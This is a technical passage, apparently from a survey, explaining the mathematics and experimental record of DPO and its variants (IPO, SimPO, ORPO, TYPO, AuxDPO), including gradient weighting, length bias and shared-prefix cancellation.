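*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which DPO and RLHF arrive at the same model. The reward model and the language model must be able to express the same set of rewards, the network must be able to represent the best models, and training must find the exact optimum. When the two networks differ in what they can express, either method may do better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) includes a case where RLHF does better because only the reward model can represent the true reward, and a reverse case where the language model can express the best policy but the reward model cannot express the true reward.

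The theorem also leaves open how well an implicit reward learned from limited data will judge new texts. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that it fitted the training pairs about as well as an explicit reward model. On five test sets that differed from the training data, its accuracy was 3% lower than the explicit model's on average and 7% lower at worst. A model that scores unfamiliar texts poorly may still write well, however, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats scoring and writing as related but separate questions.

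### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows how the loss changes the model. For one pair with margin $m$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big] = -\frac{\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))}{\sigma(m)} = -(1 - \sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m)$$

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred output's log-likelihood under the trained model, and $g_l$ the same gradient for the dispreferred output. The margin depends on θ only through the trained model, because the reference log-likelihoods are constants:

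$$\nabla_\theta\, m = \beta\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

Multiplying the two gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\; \sigma(-m)\;\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the expression in brackets raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair by the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the opposite of the recorded choice. This weight is near 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and near 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

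The table uses β = 0.1, the default value in the original experiments.

| Log-ratio of preferred output | Log-ratio of dispreferred output | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −4 | +6 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Training normally starts from a copy of the reference model. Every log-ratio is then 0, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. In the second row, the preferred output has become about 7 times as likely as before, and the dispreferred output about one-twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the weight has dropped by about a quarter. The third row has the same margin and loss, even though both outputs have become less likely. In the last row, the weight is less than a tenth of its original value.

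β also limits how far the model moves, even though the loss has no separate KL penalty. To reach a margin of 3, the two log-ratios must differ by 30 if β is 0.1, but only by 6 if β is 0.5. With the larger β, the weight shrinks after a much smaller change, and the model stays closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for summarisation.

Giving the most weight to the model's worst mistakes is sensible if the labels are reliable, but if a labeller clicked on the wrong answer, this weighting trains the model hardest on that error. *FocalPO* (2025) proposes a modified loss that gives the most weight to pairs with margins near zero and less to pairs on which the implicit reward and the label strongly disagree.

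### Progress measured from the reference model

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. SLiC gives the earlier pair, with log-likelihoods of −80 and −9, a loss of 72. DPO's loss for that pair starts at 0.693, because the reference model has the same gap of 71 and DPO subtracts it.

Because of the subtraction, a low DPO loss doesn't mean the preferred output has become the more likely one. In this example, the two outputs would be equally likely only once their log-ratios differed by 71, which is a margin of 7.1 at β = 0.1. The weight falls to 0.047 at a margin of 3 and below 0.001 at 7.1, so the pair has almost no effect on training long before the preferred output becomes more likely.

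Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out where perfect training would end. If a share α of labellers prefers $y_w$, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With α = 0.73 and β = 0.1, the last factor is about 21,000. Its logarithm is only about 10, so it would narrow a gap of 71 to 61 and leave the dispreferred output far more likely.

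In practice the models fell well short of even this optimum. Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public model trained with DPO, and found that it gave the preferred output the higher likelihood in 42% of pairs. Perfect training would have reached between 90% and 100%, depending on β. Averaging over length raised the model's figure only to 54%. They also found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of a pair. They don't propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model can write better answers without ranking two given texts correctly. Still, the result rules out the simple account that DPO trains a model to give good answers a higher likelihood than bad ones.

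Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the best RLHF model ranks every preferred output above its dispreferred partner. This condition fails when the reference model favours the dispreferred output too strongly. Their own equations weaken the claim of conditional equivalence, because the derivation of DPO uses the difference between two rewards, which has the right sign whichever output is more likely. They acknowledge that the best RLHF model also ranks such pairs wrongly. The problem they describe is real, but it comes from both methods' pull towards a poor reference model.

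### The sentiment experiment

Researchers usually cannot check how well a method optimises the RLHF objective, because nobody knows the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues built a test with a known reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, gave it the first two to eight tokens of each of 25,000 reviews and sampled four continuations each time. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers and counted the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred. Four continuations make six pairs, so the dataset had 150,000 in total.

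They then carried out 22 training runs with different methods and settings. The DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and the PPO runs used target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 steps they measured the average reward according to the classifier and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both measures matter because a method can increase its reward by moving further from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL. It beat PPO even when PPO used the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward.

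No method can do better than the exact optimum of the objective, so the last comparison shows how far PPO fell short of it. The gap reflects these particular PPO runs as much as the merits of DPO, although Rafailov and colleagues tuned one version of PPO for the task. They suggest that $\beta \log Z(x)$ may be part of PPO's difficulty. In reinforcement learning this term does not affect which model is best, but leaving it out can make the gradient estimates very noisy. PPO implementations usually train another network to estimate a baseline, which is also difficult. DPO needs no baseline because it subtracts one implicit reward from another.

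The experiment also included a baseline that raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Its gradient has the same two parts as DPO's, without the weight $\sigma(-m)$. The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through this weight, so the baseline's gradient doesn't depend on it. Nothing then limits how far training lowers the probability of the dispreferred output. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this baseline on summaries of Reddit posts, it wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its outputs were mostly meaningless.

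### Summaries and dialogues

The larger experiments used human preferences. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters, and the main judge was a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used Reddit posts and existing human judgements of summaries, as in the SLiC-HF experiment. They compared DPO and PPO models that started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written references. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so DPO may have had room to improve.

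Volunteers, mostly Stanford students, also compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way if the judgements were independent, but it is somewhat larger because many pairs were judged twice. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 65% of the time, which suggests that the summaries were often close in quality.

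The human study served as a check on GPT-4 as well, and the wording of its instructions turned out to matter:

| Judge | Share of comparisons that DPO won against PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, asked also to penalise unimportant detail | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 58% |

With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and PPO came out slightly ahead. Rafailov and colleagues used the other instructions for their main results because they brought GPT-4's judgements closer to the volunteers'. That was a reasonable choice, but changing the wording moved the result by 7 points, which is more than the 4-point gap between 61% and 57%.

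The DPO paper also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, to see whether the training carried over to other material. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, but both models lost to the references in most comparisons. Swamy and colleagues report that later comparisons instead consistently favoured methods that train on fresh outputs, as PPO does.

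The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each ending with a preferred and a dispreferred reply. No fine-tuned starting model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred replies. They recommend this whenever the model that generated the reply pairs is unavailable, because it brings the reference model closer to the data. After DPO training, GPT-4 chose the model's replies over the dataset's preferred replies more often than not. DPO also did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far more computation per question.

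This experiment had no working PPO model for comparison. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available one but could not get it to beat the untrained Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a rough substitute. GPT-4 also made plain mistakes as a judge. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred reply, "11", as the correct answer.

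## From late 2023: disputes over the sigmoid, the reference model and length

In October 2023, five months after DPO, Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the DPO loss can cancel the pull towards the reference model that its derivation assumes. Other researchers soon questioned whether the loss needs a reference model, and whether it should sum log-ratios over every token of an output. Most later variants change one of these parts of the loss.

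### When one output always wins

Suppose every labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. To fit this, the Bradley-Terry model must give that choice a probability of 1, which the sigmoid reaches only at infinity, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. The best model under the RLHF objective multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the dispreferred output gets a probability of zero for any finite β, whether 0.1 or 100.

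Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer $y_w$, three labellers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a single label is always unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have one pair and one label per prompt. The minimum of the DPO loss on such data does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β.

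Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this problem, although it fits its reward model to the same labels, because reward models in practice underfit the data. Developers regularise them, which keeps the gap between rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection.

Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the use of log-odds. They define a family of objectives

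$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where μ is the source of the outputs that labellers compared and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under that choice, raising an output's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 2.3, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), their alternative, sets $\Psi(p) = p$, which makes the first improvement worth 0.009 and the second 0.41.

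### Finite targets

IPO's reward is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the best model stays within reach of the reference even when labellers are unanimous. Like DPO, IPO needs no reinforcement learning. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

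Multiplying the IPO loss by the constant β² gives $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $m$ is the DPO margin. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses this form, which is smallest when the margin is exactly 1/2. At that margin, the two log-ratios differ by 5 when β = 0.1, so the probability of the preferred output relative to the other is about 148 times what it was under the reference model. When β = 0.5, they differ by 1, and the factor is about 2.7.

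The 1/2 appears because each pair enters the loss in both orders. Let $h$ be the difference between the log-ratios. The target for $h$ is $1/\beta$ in the order $(y_w, y_l)$, because the first output won. Reversing the order changes the difference to $-h$, and its target is 0 because the first output lost. The sum $(h - 1/\beta)^2 + h^2$ is smallest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$.

If many people judge the same pair and a share α prefers $y_w$, the best margin under IPO is α − 1/2. That is 0.01 when 51% prefer it, 0.49 when 99% do and 0.5 when everyone does. The corresponding margins under DPO are 0.04, 4.6 and infinity.

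Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible outputs and no prompt. The data had one comparison for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on A for every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as β grew. The result confirms the algebra, but they trained no language models, so it doesn't show how much DPO overfits in ordinary use.

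Conservative DPO is a milder answer, which keeps the sigmoid and applies label smoothing. It assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong:

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The minimum is now at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. A single label then has the same effect as if 90% of a large group of annotators had agreed on it.

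The slope of each loss shows how its effect on a pair changes as the margin grows. Training widens the margin where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive. For comparison, the table includes the hinge loss on the same margin, with a threshold of 1.

| Margin | DPO | Hinge | IPO, as $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1 | −1 | −0.40 |
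| 1 | −0.27 | −1 just below, 0 just above | +1 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0 | +9 | +0.09 |

At a margin of 5, DPO still pushes the two outputs apart, but with about 1/75 of its initial force. Conservative DPO pulls them together gently, with a slope that never exceeds ε, while IPO pulls them together hard. IPO's strong pull seems excessive for an easy pair, such as a sensible answer and a string of gibberish, which the model may separate widely just by learning from other examples.

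IPO also leaves some of DPO's problems unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that it controls the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from the reference. Both outputs can therefore become less likely while the loss is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking can also be wrong at zero loss. For the earlier pair, with reference log-likelihoods of −80 and −9, IPO's loss at β = 0.1 reaches zero once the gap has shrunk from 71 to 66. IPO is still useful for theoretical work because its best model has an explicit formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses that formula to separate the effect of the reference model from the effect of how the outputs were sampled.

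### How much the reference model protects

Training always ends before the margin becomes infinite, and DPO-trained models usually resemble their reference models. Hu and colleagues attribute this resemblance to limits outside the loss, such as early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the network's restricted capacity. Even so, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still describes DPO as prone to overfitting.

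Relying on those limits creates a problem, because the derivation of DPO assumes there are none. Hu and colleagues showed this in a three-output problem by training one model on the DPO loss and another on the RLHF objective with the true reward. The results matched almost exactly. When they added the same weight-decay penalty to both, the results differed, and the difference grew with the penalty. DPO may still work well under such conditions, but its equivalence with RLHF can't explain why.

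Hu and colleagues also object to how DPO uses a reference model that is already good. Suppose that 75% of labellers prefer A to B, and that the reference model writes A 75% of the time and B 25%, so that it arguably already reflects people's preferences perfectly. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the reference odds of 3 to 1 by the labellers' odds of 3 to 1. The optimal odds are therefore 9 to 1, and the model writes A 90% of the time. More generally, they prove that if a loss from a class that includes DPO and IPO improves the model on prompts where the reference is poor, it must also make the model worse on prompts where the reference was ideal.

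Their alternative, TYPO, takes the reference model out of the sigmoid and puts it in a separate term:

$$L_{\text{TYPO}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference model. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the reference model's own outputs likely. In another three-output test, Hu and colleagues generated preferences from a distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a very weak pull towards the reference, TYPO came close to reproducing those proportions, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first output. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues likewise criticise RLHF's objective, which DPO inherits, for favouring such one-answer solutions. Always giving the best answer is fine for arithmetic,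 but it's a real drawback for story ideas.

### Length enters through the sum

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up in long outputs. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in two answers by 0.02, and one answer has 100 tokens and the other 300. Their log-ratios are 2 and 6. With β = 0.1, the longer answer's implicit reward in DPO is higher by 0.4, which implies a 60% probability that it is preferred, solely because it is longer. A uniform fall of 0.02 would favour the shorter answer by the same amount.

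Whether this makes the model's answers longer or shorter depends on the data. Labellers often choose the more detailed answer. If preferred outputs are usually longer, training can lower the loss by making the model more likely to continue, even where the extra text adds nothing.

The SLiC-HF summarisation experiment indicates the rough size of the effect. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries raised the average length from 24 words to 31, and SLiC-HF's summed loss raised it to 41. Imitation can account for the first increase, but the second came from adding the contrast with the dispreferred summaries. SLiC-HF's ranking term has no reference model, so this is evidence about summed losses in general, not a direct test of DPO.

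Length also distorts the scores that researchers use to compare methods. In the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a language model judges a model's answers against those of a fixed competitor. A length-controlled version estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The length correction raised its win rate by about half, from 4.5% to 6.7%.

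### SimPO: averages and no reference model

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant γ is a target gap. In the earlier pair with 100 and 10 tokens, the averages of −0.8 and −0.9 are already in the right order. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the number inside the sigmoid is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, and the pair gets a weight of 0.69. Without γ the weight would be 0.45. The target gap therefore keeps training focused on pairs that the model ranks correctly by only a small margin. SimPO still has its minimum at an infinite gap, whereas the hinge loss stops widening the gap once it reaches the target.

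The argument for the change is that DPO trains the model's likelihoods relative to a reference model, but the model generates text from its own probabilities alone. *ConfPO* (2025), which builds on SimPO, gives this mismatch as a reason for redefining the reward. SimPO also uses less memory and computation than DPO, though the difference is smaller when DPO users compute the reference log-likelihoods once before training.

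Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that one can read SimPO as having a uniform reference model, which gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/V$. The log-likelihood of an output is then $-|y|\log V$. Averaged over length, this is $-\log V$ for every output, so it cancels when two outputs are compared. Because a uniform model writes random tokens, using it as the reference does nothing to preserve the abilities the model had before preference training. Preserving them depends instead on a low learning rate, a short training run and good data. Averaging over length also gives each token of a short output more influence than each token of a long one (ten times more in the example), and tokens that both outputs share at the start no longer cancel exactly.

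### ORPO: everything in one stage

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), from the 2024 paper by Hong, Lee and Thorne, drops the reference model and the separate round of supervised fine-tuning. It trains on both objectives at once. Let $p(y)$ be the length-normalised probability of an output, $p(y) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$. Then

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

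The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred output. The second compares the odds of the two outputs. For the pair above, $p$ is 0.449 for the preferred output and 0.407 for the other, the odds are 0.82 and 0.69, and the ranking term before weighting is 0.61. Odds are close to probabilities when $p$ is small but grow much faster as $p$ nears 1. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.10 to the log-probability but 2.40 to the log-odds.

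ORPO needs only one model and one training run, and its supervised term trains the model directly on the preferred output. However, it has no stated optimum of the kind RLHF has, and the developer has to choose λ by trial and error. The single run also combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, which may need different learning rates.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found an overlap between ORPO's two terms. Writing $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the two probabilities, the ranking term equals

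$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

The first part is the supervised loss again, and the second is the unlikelihood penalty from 2019, applied to a whole output. They therefore replaced the explicit supervised term with an ordinary fine-tuning stage beforehand and added a constant β to scale the log-odds. Both changes improved ORPO's results. The resulting loss is similar in form to DPO's, but training no longer takes a single stage, which was ORPO's main selling point.

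### Is the log-ratio the right reward?

SimPO and ORPO replace the log-ratio. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Information* that, under certain conditions, the log-ratio is the only reward that leads to the right model. Their central idea is that preference labels may describe the change a model needs rather than the distribution it should end up with.

In the example of the already good reference model, labellers preferred A to B by 3 to 1, and the reference model wrote them in the same ratio. Hu and colleagues took the labels as a description of the goal, so the model should have stayed where it was. But the same labels could arise in another way. Suppose the preferred outputs come from the reference model, which writes A and B at 3 to 1, and the dispreferred outputs come from a worse model that writes them at 1 to 1. Among pairs with one A and one B, A is then the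 preferred output three times out of four. Here the labels reflect a tripling of the odds of A from the worse model to the reference. If the target model is meant to triple the odds again, it should write A and B at 9 to 1, which is exactly DPO's answer with β = 1. A loss that fits the labels with $\log\pi_\theta$ alone would stop at 3 to 1.

In general, Won and colleagues require that

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

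where $\pi_l$ is the source of the dispreferred outputs and $\pi^*$ is the target. They prove that preference training then recovers $\pi^*$ if and only if the reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a constant. The proof also assumes enough data to cover all possible outputs.

These conditions are demanding. In the standard recipe, both outputs come from the same model and a person chooses between them, so there is no separate source of bad outputs. Won and colleagues reply that developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs, which brings it close to the source of those outputs. They also link the condition to a more familiar assumption, that the gap between good and bad outputs widens from the worse model to the reference and again from the reference to the target. Some β will always fit such a progression for the two outputs of one pair, but the theorem requires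 the much stronger condition that a single β fits every output.

They tested the theorem by constructing data that meets the condition exactly, with a model that is a list of adjustable scores. The DPO reward came closer to the target than those of SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and one other loss. This was a check of the mathematics, since the data favoured DPO by design. They also report that real instruction-following datasets fit their account better than the alternative, in which labels describe the target directly.

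The log-sigmoid is not necessarily the right loss, even when the log-ratio is the right reward. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) generalises the DPO loss to a family of losses that all lead to the same target model.

### When the model cannot express the target

The uniqueness theorem assumes the model can represent any distribution over texts. Gopalan and colleagues reach their less favourable conclusion by restricting only what the network can express. They keep the standard assumptions about the data, that outputs come from the reference model and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

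The two papers are therefore compatible. Won and colleagues show which reward to use when the model can reach the target, given a particular kind of data, while Gopalan and colleagues show that the same reward can mislead when it cannot. Gopalan and colleagues' analysis is most accurate for large β, where the model stays near the reference, so it is less informative about the small values that many developers use.

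Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each output during training. In the earlier three-output example, where the model can only trade A against B and DPO lowered the average reward from 1 to 0.97, AuxDPO can split the true rewards into two parts:

$$(1,\; 2,\; 0) = (-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + (1.5,\; 1.5,\; 0)$$

The model can express the first part, which favours B. The extra numbers account for the second, which doesn't change the best model here because A and B gain equally. At β = 10 the average reward then rises to about 1.02, as it would under RLHF with the true reward. A penalty limits the extra numbers to adjustments that don't change the best model, so they can't replace what the model should learn.

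Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in many subjects:

| Preference data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preference data (UltraFeedback) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| Other questions from MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

The lead is large in the first row, where the training data differs from the test data, and smaller in the second. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because we can't tell in a real model whether misspecification caused DPO's shortfall. The winning method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, as is usual in this literature.

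### What remains after equal tuning

To compare the losses on equal terms, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method the same fine-tuned starting model and a β. In their main comparisons, they tried at least six values of β with four learning rates. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, general instructions and mathematics. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse, and many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared.

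The choice between log-ratios and odds ratios made little difference. Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, compare the two outputs, while pointwise losses raise the score of each preferred output and lower the score of each dispreferred output separately. The pairwise losses generally did better, and the gap appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to biases specific to each prompt. A shift that affects both outputs of a pair equally cancels in a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss has to fit it.

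*ConfPO* gives SimPO more credit, describing significant gains over DPO on two chat benchmarks, while many other variants showed no consistent advantage. Differences in tuning could explain the disagreement. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) offers a third comparison, with scores averaged over eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and writing:

| Model | Before alignment | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
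|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |

Apart from ORPO's collapse on Llama, the methods score within 0.2 points of one another on each model, and SimPO is ahead of DPO on one and behind on the other. On SmolLM, all three scored slightly below the model they started from. ORPO's collapse may be due to its settings, given how much it gained from a separate fine-tuning stage and a tuned β in the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Someone choosing a loss would probably gain more from a careful search over β and the learning rate than from switching from DPO to another pairwise loss.

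## From 2024: why a shared prefix cancels, and when it does not

The two outputs of a preference pair often begin with the same words. Two solutions to a maths problem may agree until one makes a mistake, and two records that a model extracts from a document may differ in a single label. In plain DPO the shared tokens cancel, so masking them out of the loss changes nothing. Several papers since 2024 have nevertheless treated such openings as a problem for DPO, and one group of researchers masked them out.

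### The proof

Let $p$ be the shared prefix, $a$ the rest of the preferred output and $b$ the rest of the dispreferred one. A sequence log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so we can split it at the divergence point:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) = \log \pi(p \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, p)$$

$$\log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi(p \mid x) + \log \pi(b \mid x, p)$$

The first term on the right is the same in both lines because each prefix token follows the same prompt and earlier tokens in both outputs, and the model's prediction for a token depends only on what comes before it. This is true of both the trained model and the reference model.

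Now write $R$ for the log-ratio of a stretch of text, for instance $R(a) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,p) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,p)$. The DPO margin is

$$m = \beta\big[R(p) + R(a)\big] - \beta\big[R(p) + R(b)\big] = \beta\big[R(a) - R(b)\big]$$

The prefix drops out of $m$ for every value of θ, so it also drops out of the derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,p) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x,p)\big]$$

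The proof works for any loss that depends on the outputs only through $m$, including IPO and conservative DPO. The same subtraction removes the prefix from SLiC's ranking term.

At a shared prefix position, the two log-likelihoods contribute equal and opposite gradients, so prefix tokens cancel as prediction targets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, seems to disagree, stating that the gradient flows through every token position in both outputs, with no masking. This is correct for each log-likelihood taken separately. It is also correct in that the model uses the prefix to predict the endings, so the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,p)$ passes back through the model's internal representation of the prefix.

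### A worked pair

Suppose training has produced these log-likelihoods:

| Text | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | −12.0 | −11.5 | −0.5 |
| Preferred ending | −4.0 | −5.0 | +1.0 |
| Dispreferred ending | −6.0 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| Whole preferred output | −16.0 | −16.5 | +0.5 |
| Whole dispreferred output | −18.0 | −16.7 | −1.3 |

The difference between the log-ratios is 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8 for the whole outputs and 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 for the endings alone. With β = 0.1, both give a margin of 0.18, a loss of 0.607 and a pair weight of 0.455.

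The prefix in this example has fallen to about 61% of its reference probability, and the loss would be the same if it had fallen much further. If the prefix log-ratio were −3 instead of −0.5, the two outputs would have log-ratios of −2.0 and −3.8, which still differ by 1.8. The preferred output would then be about a seventh as likely as under the reference model. So DPO has no term that keeps a shared opening likely, even when the opening is correct.

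### Identical tokens after the divergence point

Tokens shared by both answers cancel only if the contexts before them are also identical. Suppose a model has to label the word "accuracy" in a scientific abstract. The preferred record labels it "Metric", the dispreferred one labels it "OtherScientificTerm", and the same punctuation and further records follow in both. The text before the label cancels, but the text after it stays in the loss because the model predicts it after different labels. If that later text has a log-ratio of 0.3 after the preferred label and −0.2 after the dispreferred one, it adds 0.5 to the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

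Where the outputs diverge therefore matters a great deal. Almost the whole of a long list comes after the divergence point if the wrong label is in the first record, but almost nothing does if it is in the last. The shared prefix is also counted in tokens, not characters, so the numbers 23 and 28 share no prefix if the tokeniser makes each one a single token, even though both start with a 2.

### Prefixes that move anyway

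The same parameters produce the probabilities of the prefix and of the endings, so training on the endings can change the prefix too. Let $g_p$, $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the three stretches of text. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the prefix log-likelihood changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\; g_p \cdot (g_a - g_b)$$

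The dot product is usually not zero. Any change in the prefix's log-likelihood changes both outputs' log-likelihoods by the same amount, so it does not show in the margin. For example, if a step raises the log-likelihood of the preferred ending by 0.3, lowers that of the dispreferred ending by 0.3 and lowers that of the prefix by 0.5, the whole outputs change by −0.2 and −0.8. Both outputs become less likely, even though the margin between them grows by 0.6.

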